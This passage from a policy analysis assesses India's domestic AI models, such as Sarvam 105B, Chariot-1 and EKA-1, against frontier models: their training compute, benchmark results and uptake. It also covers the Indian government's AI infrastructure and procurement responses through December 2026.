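Chariot is one of the first four teams the government selected. Those four were Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI, so Chariot is probably Gan AI under a new name. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the team trained three model sizes together, for hardware ranging from data centres to phones, and that this was 62% faster than training them separately.

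### How much computing Sarvam 105B took

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each training token. Making the prediction takes two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four.

For Sarvam 105B, that gives:

6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ operations

The estimate covers only the main training run. It leaves out the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the failed experiments, and the upgrade that Sarvam released in November.

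No comparable estimate appears to exist for Fable 5 or any other frontier model of 2026, because their developers no longer publish parameter or token counts. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a leading model that year. That is nearly 700 times the total for Sarvam 105B, and the newest models have probably required more. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, a threshold about 135 times Sarvam 105B's total.

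A shortage of chips explains only part of this difference. Sarvam reportedly had 4,096 H100s for six months. If they ran at 40% of their peak speed, which is typical of a well-run training job, they could have completed the 105B run in a little over five days. At half that speed, the final runs for both models would have taken about two weeks. Most of the six months must have gone to other things, such as testing designs, preparing data, reinforcement learning and waiting for machines. A second attempt at training from scratch should need less of this than the first.

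Sarvam could therefore train a larger model. In July it announced one with more than a trillion parameters, again from scratch and in India (Kanchwala, in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*). That is roughly ten times as many parameters as Sarvam 105B, but the computing needed for training depends on how many are active at a time. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time. A similar model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about four times as much computing as Sarvam 105B, still far less than Grok 4.

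### Results in Indian languages and speech

Indian developers have the best chance of leading in Indian languages, partly because foreign companies have focused on them less. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into pieces called tokens, often produces many more tokens for a Tamil or Odia word than for an English one. Users pay by the token, so the same question costs more in Tamil, and it also takes longer to answer. Sarvam built a tokeniser for all 22 languages that India's constitution recognises. Chariot's tokeniser maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters, and the company says OpenAI's produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens.

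Sarvam reports that its 105B model won about 90% of comparisons with rival models in Indian languages. For the test, the company wrote 110 questions in English, 50 of them general conversation and the rest science, mathematics and coding. It translated them into 22 languages, using both the native script and the Latin letters that many Indians use in text messages. Google's Gemini 3 then compared answers from two models at a time and chose the better answer based on fluency, correct language, usefulness and length.

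Fluent answers in Santali or Manipuri would be an achievement, and testing in Latin letters made sense because many customers type that way. But Sarvam designed the test and used an AI model to judge the answers. The questions were also translations, which may be easier for a model to answer than a loan question worded by a farmer in Odisha.

Sarvam's later results give more reason for caution. On 22 November it replaced the weights of its 105B model with an improved version, Sarvam-105B-1711. On the Indian-language measure Sarvam used for this release, the new version scored 79.1 and the February version only 30.1, according to the Taiwanese report *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026). The February version had won nine comparisons in ten on a different test, so the results do not contradict each other, but it still had a lot of room to improve on this one.

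Foreign competition is also getting better. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's technical report on its open models, describes about 2.8 trillion tokens of training text in 22 Indian languages, which Nvidia made by translating English documents with one of Google's open models. Most of the text is in the twelve languages that Nvidia prioritized. The total is nearly a quarter as much text as Sarvam 105B was trained on in all languages. Translated text is a poor guide to how people speak, so Indian teams with their own recordings and documents may keep an advantage. They can also train on text translated this way.

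There is less evidence on speech models. Chariot's reads text aloud in English and ten Indian languages, and Sarvam sells one model that transcribes speech and another that produces it. No outside group appears to have published a comparison of either company's speech models with the latest American ones, so a lender choosing a voice for its phone line would have to run its own trial.

### Results in coding and long tasks

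Users in India wanted Fable 5 mainly for programming and complicated office work, and Mythos 5 was for finding security flaws. Sarvam published its own results for the 105B model beside those of three open-weight models of similar size: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and two Chinese models.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 (mathematics problems) | 98.6 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
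| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming puzzles) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| Tau2 (customer service with tools) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

Sarvam does best at mathematics and customer service. SWE-Bench Verified is the benchmark closest to a programmer's daily work. It gives the model a bug report from a real project and checks whether its fix passes the project's tests. Sarvam 105B ranks third of the four models on it, but that ranking is doubtful because its model card, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, lists Qwen's score as 60.9 instead of 34.5, which would put Sarvam last.

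Other results from Sarvam are encouraging for short, well-defined problems. The 105B model solved six of the eight problems in a February 2026 programming contest. The contest took place after the period covered by the model's training text, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. It also got 70 of 75 questions right on its first attempt at a January 2026 paper of JEE Main, India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. The model only reads text, so Sarvam had Google's Gemini 3 Pro describe the exam's diagrams for it.

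Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), an outside evaluation from April, is much less favorable. On the evaluator's index, which combines many tests, Sarvam 105B scored 18, compared with 23 for GLM-4.5-Air, 27 for Mistral Small 4 and 33 for GPT-OSS-120B. Sarvam 30B scored 12, compared with 30 for the Chinese model GLM-4.7-Flash.

Sarvam 105B's weakest result was on TerminalBench Hard, which tests whether a model can complete difficult computer tasks by typing commands. It completed 1.5% of them, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. Both Sarvam models also tended to guess. The 105B model scored minus 60 on a test of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and lets a model decline to answer. However, it beat GLM-4.5-Air by 25 to 21 on a group of agent tasks, which fits its good customer-service result.

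Sarvam aimed its November upgrade at this stronger side, and its average on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9. According to a post on X that Kanchwala cites, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI scored 66.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from Google scored 74.0. Those models are current, which makes this a better comparison than the ones from February, but they are also among the cheapest that Google and OpenAI sell. Sarvam places its own model in the "Flash-Lite" class, so it does not claim to compete with Fable 5.

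The new scores come from Sarvam's own testing, and according to the model card, nobody has independently checked them in banks, call centres or government offices. Artificial Analysis tested the February weights. The upgrade may well do better on its index, but a conversational score of 73.9 is not evidence that the model can now repair a large program.

Cybersecurity is the biggest gap in the evidence. Soket names it as one of EKA-1's purposes, but no Indian model appears to have a published score for finding flaws in real software.

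### The claim that Indian models reach 80% of frontier capacity

On 9 November 2026, Business Standard reported an unnamed official's claim that some domestic models now had up to 80% of the capacity of the best frontier models. The official did not name the Indian models, the frontier models or any test used to compare them. The article also describes official plans to push government bodies towards Indian models, so the figure could influence government decisions.

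Without a measure, almost any percentage can be defended. Sarvam 105B alone produces all of these:

| Measure | Sarvam 105B | Compared with | Sarvam's score as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 98.6 | GPT-OSS-120B, 97.0 | 102% |
| Conversational agents (November version) | 73.9 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 74.0 | Almost 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 45.0 | Claude Sonnet 4, 66.6 | 68% |
| Artificial Analysis index | 18 | GPT-OSS-120B, 33 | 55% |
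| TerminalBench Hard | 1.5% | GLM-4.5-Air, 20.5% | 7% |

None of the rivals in the table was a frontier model in November 2026. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of them at fixing software, came out in May 2025. The lower percentages would probably be even lower against Fable 5.

Easy tests also raise the percentage. When every model gets at least 97% of the mathematics problems right, the test no longer distinguishes good models from excellent ones. An average over many such tests could easily be 80% even if a model fails at the hardest work.

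Even if an Indian model's score on a test is accurately reported as 80% of a frontier model's, the gap between them in practice grows with the length of the task. Suppose the frontier model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and the Indian model manages 80% of that, or about 79%. On a one-step job, such as answering a customer's question, the Indian model is worse but still useful. On a 20-step job where one mistake ruins the result, the frontier model succeeds about 82% of the time and the Indian model about 1%. The difference would usually be smaller in practice because real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes.

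The official's number might be accurate for some model on some test, perhaps one in Indian languages, but it is very likely too high for Indian AI in general. S. Krishnan's figure of 60–70% for the models that tested government code in July has the same problem.

### Who uses the models

Sarvam's models have the clearest evidence of use, mostly in the company's own products. Sarvam put its 30B model into Samvaad, a service that lets companies handle phone calls and chats with AI agents, and its 105B model into Indus, an assistant for the public. It has since put the upgraded 105B model into Samvaad and an office version of Indus, mainly for banks and government departments. In November it released Prism, a model based on Sarvam 105B that makes quick decisions and can run on companies' own machines, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms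 Response Time*.

Investors expect Sarvam to gain more customers. HCLTech put $150 million into Sarvam in June as part of a $234 million round, and the two companies plan to build language models and AI products for HCLTech's clients around the world (CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026)). This could get Sarvam's models into large companies faster than Sarvam could on its own.

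Downloads from AIKosh, the government's platform for models and data, are low. In early December, Sarvam AI's AIKosh page *sarvam-105b* (2026) showed 764 downloads after nine months. Sarvam 30B had 221, Chariot-1 had 2, and EKA-1 had none after about a month. Most developers probably get Sarvam's models from Hugging Face, the usual international site, or use them through the API, so the AIKosh figures understate their use. Still, having no downloads is a poor sign for EKA-1, which the government had publicly launched.

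The file in Chariot-1's listing is also only 1.10 GB, but 11 billion parameters would take up about 22 GB at the usual precision and over 5 GB even when heavily compressed. The file may contain the smallest of the three model sizes that Chariot trained, or only part of the 11-billion-parameter model.

### Whether an Indian model could replace a withdrawn American one

If Washington cut off access to a cheap American model that a lender used to answer customers by phone in Hindi or Tamil, Sarvam 105B could probably replace it. Sarvam's tests suggest the quality of conversation would be similar. The lender would need to give the model its own documents to answer from, because the February version often guessed when asked for facts.

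It would need little hardware. A compressed version of the upgraded model takes up 65 GB and fits on one Nvidia card with 96 GB of memory, while many large open models need a server with eight H100s. One card could serve only a limited number of customers at once, and a careful lender would buy at least two.

Sarvam's API is also cheap. The company's documentation, *Sarvam-105B*, lists prices of Rs 10 per million input tokens and Rs 25 per million output tokens until the end of 2026. A bank handling a million questions a month, of the length assumed earlier, would pay about Rs 32,500 a month, or roughly $350. This is double the earlier estimate, which used lower prices, but still trivial for a bank. Sarvam claims to cost less than a fifth as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, based on a blended Sarvam price of about $0.15 per million tokens, which assumes three input tokens for every output token.

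Sarvam 105B reads only text, so a bank would need a second model to extract the text from scanned loan forms. An office with a poor internet connection could use ZenteiQ's Dhir models to answer questions about documents, but these models are too small for complicated disputes.

Programmers who lost Fable 5 would find no Indian model close to it. They would do better with another American model, if one was still available, or with a Chinese open-weight model on Indian servers. Six of the eight models that Sarvam itself offers through Token Factory are Chinese, according to Faisal. Kumar says that hosting other companies' models does not conflict with Sarvam training its own. Hosting them is a reasonable business decision, because customers who need a stronger model than Sarvam 105B can stay with an Indian supplier.

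An agency that lost Mythos 5 would have even less to replace it with. Sarvam 105B's score on TerminalBench Hard suggests that the model would struggle with the long series of commands that a search for security flaws usually requires. CERT-In could still try EKA-1 on code with known flaws and count how many it finds. This test would cost very little, and the government would learn far more from it than from another benchmark score.

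## What the government had decided by December 2026

By early December 2026, nearly six months after the US order, the Indian government does not appear to have approved any new programme for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. NITI Aayog had not published a review of the gaps in India's AI strategy, and the IndiaAI Mission still had the five-year budget that the Cabinet approved in March 2024. But officials had changed how the Mission would pay for GPUs, and were considering whether critical government bodies should use Indian models.

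In July, the Cabinet approved Rs 1,27,500 crore for chips under Semicon 2.0, one of seven decisions together worth Rs 2,19,353 crore, according to Free Press Journal's *Cabinet Approves ₹2.19 Lakh Crore Projects Including Semicon 2.0 And Mobile Scheme*.

### NITI Aayog's review

No minister appears to have announced a decision based on NITI Aayog's advice. NITI Aayog may have given that advice privately, since the June report said that the government had asked for recommendations but not that it would publish them. Nobody outside the government can therefore say what NITI Aayog recommended.

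NITI Aayog published a related report, *Data Centre Evaluation Framework to Help States Plan for Sustainable Growth*, on 14 October. It recommends that states treat data centres as strategic infrastructure and not just investment projects, according to Rediff's *Why NITI Aayog Wants Data Centres Treated As Strategic Infrastructure* (2026). The report is mainly a planning guide rather than a national security document. It calls for a list of "readiness gaps", with a completion date and someone responsible for closing each gap. If a site needed a new substation, for example, the state would settle who must build it and by when. Each project would also need a plan for its eventual closure.

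These are gaps in what a state has ready for a building project, such as power, water and land. An American company's data centre could pass such tests as easily as an Indian company's. The framework could still speed up construction, because it proposes that the central government give states common standards and templates. A typical data centre in India can need 30 to 40 approvals, according to *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group.

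Templates will not fix India's shortage of transmission lines, though. In the second quarter of 2026, that shortage left more than 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar power unused. That averages about 3,700 megawatts, more than twice the capacity of all India's data centres. Even with better lines, data centres would need another source of power at night.

### The Mission's second phase

Plans for a bigger Mission predate the US order. In 2025 unnamed sources told *Business Standard* that the government wanted to nearly double the outlay, to about Rs 20,000 crore over five years. The money would subsidise more GPUs and bring in more companies to build models. "They want to double it but in blocks," said one source quoted by Lakshmi T. Another said the government had not yet decided how much to add or when.

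Vaishnaw outlined a "Mission 2.0" at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Vajiram and Ravi's *IndiaAI Mission 2.0*, a summary of newspaper reports for civil-service exam candidates, lists plans for 20,000 more GPUs, more research and Indian chip development. Small businesses would get ready-made AI tools through a shared platform similar to UPI, India's instant-payment system. The summary gives no budget. It says part of the goal is to expand AI "without reliance on external approvals or foreign technological gatekeepers". Those may be the exam company's words rather than the minister's, but they show that people connected Mission 2.0 with concerns about foreign control four months before the US order.

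Soon after the order, officials described a broader overhaul of the Mission, with a review covering sovereignty, safety, talent and research, according to Telecomlive's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion*. "The question is no longer simply about creating another model," officials said, since tens of thousands of open-source models were already available. They wanted critical infrastructure, data and capabilities to remain available to Indians whatever happened abroad. This aim is more precise than "domestic control" because it concerns whether a service keeps running and leaves open who owns it.

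The article supports the June report that the government was considering widening the Mission, although its sources are also unnamed and may be some of the same people. It does not say whether this review was connected to the one assigned to NITI Aayog. Officials told Telecomlive that they were discussing more money but had not made final decisions on the budget or the new structure.

The Cabinet does not appear to have approved a second phase since then. On 9 November, Business Standard still gave the Mission's outlay as Rs 10,372 crore. The government had set the Mission's 2026-27 budget of Rs 1,000 crore months before the order, so the next budget, normally presented in February, will better show whether the order changed spending on the Mission.

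Raising the five-year limit would do little by itself, because the Mission had used so little of its existing outlay.

### Paying for five years of GPU time

On 11 July Vaishnaw assured technology executives in Hyderabad that India would expand its computing capacity, but he gave no figure or date in the remarks reported in Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). The closest thing to a result came in October, when unnamed officials described a plan to buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs. It would probably cost about Rs 5,000 crore, roughly half the extra money from doubling the Mission's budget.

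Buying time in advance also means the government pays for chips that sit idle. Only 22% of the GPUs in the existing pool were reported to be busy. If the same share of new GPUs were busy and the government paid Rs 115 an hour for each one, every hour of actual use would cost more than Rs 500. Newer chips may attract more users, but the government would need to find users as well as chips.

In a cut-off, the government could assign prepaid GPU time to people who had just lost a foreign model. The providers' other GPUs might already be busy with foreign customers, who would pay more than the Mission does, according to officials quoted by Business Standard. A hospital looking for GPUs the day after a cut-off might have to wait or pay more unless the government had reserved some for emergencies.

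Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI developers, who are short of chips, to want to rent India's spare capacity while US export controls don't fully cover remote use of chips. If many rented it, the US might restrict chip sales to India. A policy meant to keep Indian providers profitable could therefore make their chip supply less secure.

### Indian models for critical government work

On 9 November, Business Standard reported the proposal that comes closest to a direct response to the risk of a cut-off. Unnamed senior officials said the central government would probably push for Indian models and AI agents in critical sectors that the state owns and runs, such as defence and aerospace. One said this could include asking critical central and state government departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely.

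That would presumably cover the armed forces, the space agency ISRO and the state-owned aircraft maker Hindustan Aeronautics. Private banks and software companies could keep using Claude or GPT for their ordinary business. It is less clear which models a state-owned bank, a state electricity company or a private contractor writing software for a fighter jet could use.

Officials had not said which departments counted as critical, when the policy would start or whether it would be binding. "Asking" a department to avoid a model could mean anything from advice to a ban in its purchasing rules. It was also unclear how the policy would treat foreign open-weight models, which their developers cannot switch off, and whether a model would count as Indian if an Indian company had adapted it from a foreign one, as Sarvam did with its earlier Sarvam M.

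Defence has gone furthest, and was already developing "air-gapped" language models, which run on machines with no connection to outside networks. The official said that defence and some other sectors had been told to review how they could use the Mission's models and agents. For an air-gapped system, using an Indian model adds little protection against a cut-off, because no foreign company can reach the machine. A military buyer may still prefer an Indian model because it can question the people who trained it and has less reason to fear tampering by a foreign intelligence service.

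How much performance a department should give up for continuity depends on how long it can stop work. Suppose that a foreign model completes 90% of an office's tasks and an Indian one completes 60%. If the foreign model were unavailable for 18 days a year, as Fable 5 was in June, the office would still complete about 86% of the year's tasks, even if it did nothing during the outage. The two models would complete the same number of tasks if the foreign one were unavailable for about four months a year.

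These numbers are invented, but they show why a short outage is a weak argument for using a less capable model all year. The office could also use the foreign model and keep the Indian one as a backup. The argument for an Indian model is much stronger where a system cannot stop for even an hour, such as one that helps operators identify incoming aircraft, or where staff must not send secret material to a foreign company.

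A complete ban would do the most harm in cybersecurity. News that CERT-In had gained access to Claude Mythos came six days before the press reported the proposal to avoid foreign frontier models. CERT-In is a government agency doing critical work, so it would need an exemption to keep using the model.

The official described the goal as having "enough technological capability to use these models in crucial sectors", which suggests that the models are not all ready, despite the same official's 80% claim. Officials were also talking to the chosen developers about expanding what their models can do. Government contracts would give those developers steadier income and real problems to work on. But if departments had no choice of supplier, the developers would have less reason to improve.

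A preference for Indian models, with exemptions, is therefore easier to defend than a ban on foreign ones. A department could use an Indian model when it was good enough and a foreign one when that was much better, and could practise working without the foreign one. Officials have not said which version they favour.

### The delayed consultation paper

The government also missed its own deadline for a public paper on AI, which concerns regulation rather than infrastructure. On 8 October, Vaishnaw had promised to release it within a month. In Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he called safety in the use of AI the paper's most important subject, and also mentioned deepfakes and training people in new skills. He said legislation alone could not govern AI and wanted a "techno-legal solution" combining law and technology. The paper would form the basis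 of India's regulatory framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026).

Vaishnaw said on 23 October that the risks of AI now justified a law, EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported. Months earlier, the government had said that India did not yet need a law covering every sector.

On 6 December, four weeks after the deadline, MeitY had still not released the consultation paper. The ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper linked the delay to global concerns over AI and encryption, which keeps payments and messages private. A ministry has good reason not to publish rules that new models have already made outdated, but developers will keep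 releasing models, so MeitY could give this reason indefinitely.

The paper has little bearing on domestic control. A rule against deepfakes can apply equally to Indian and American video models, but it would not keep either available. A law could help more directly if it required critical services to keep a tested fallback, or required foreign suppliers to give notice before withdrawing a model. The fallback requirement would be more useful, because a supplier under a US order with a 90-minute deadline could not obey a notice rule.

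### Progress on the June aims

India is getting many more data centres, which was one of the aims reported in June. Rhodium Group counts more than $300 billion in investment commitments over the past year and expects operating capacity to at least triple within three years. Companies have not yet spent most of that money, and some projects may never open. Rhodium expects the new centres to serve mainly global cloud companies, because Indian demand is too low to use all their capacity.

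The tax holiday for foreign cloud companies, which predates the US order, helps explain the boom. Rhodium considers the tax holiday fairly secure, but thinks the states are more likely to withdraw their own concessions on land and power, because they justified those concessions by promising jobs that data centres cannot deliver.

The government was preparing to take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The stake would be worth $15–30 million at Sarvam's reported valuation of $1.5 billion. Taxpayers would get something back if Sarvam succeeds, but a stake that small would not let the government decide whom Sarvam serves or whether it keeps a model running.

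Most of the reported progress on skills comes from the existing Mission. *IndiaAI Mission*, ANI's July report on Vaishnaw's reply to Parliament, lists 27 data and AI labs and 58 approved centres of excellence. The government had counted 31 labs a year earlier, so the definition may have changed, but the figures show no rapid growth. In Hyderabad, Vaishnaw asked companies to help universities keep their courses up to date. He also welcomed a proposal for "data trusts", which would hold Indian data from particular industries for start-ups and researchers. He said a pilot could begin at IIT Hyderabad.

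The June report also mentioned wider use of AI in government. By August the Mission had produced 62 prototypes and 20 tools in use, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. Developers must have started most of these before the order.

| Aim reported in June | Action by early December | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Find gaps in India's AI strategy | NITI Aayog published a planning guide for data centres, but no gap review | No news of the review since June |
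| Build India's own AI infrastructure | Officials planned to buy five years of time on 10,000 GPUs and discussed a larger Mission | Reported from unnamed officials; no Cabinet approval of a larger Mission |
| Add data centres in India | Companies committed more than $300 billion in a year, mainly to serve global cloud companies | Announced by companies; much of it still to be built |
| Train a skilled workforce | The Mission continued to set up labs and approve centres of excellence | Part of the Mission approved in 2024; no new programme announced |
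| Offer fiscal incentives | The tax holiday for foreign cloud companies continued | Approved before the order; no new incentive for Indian-controlled AI announced |
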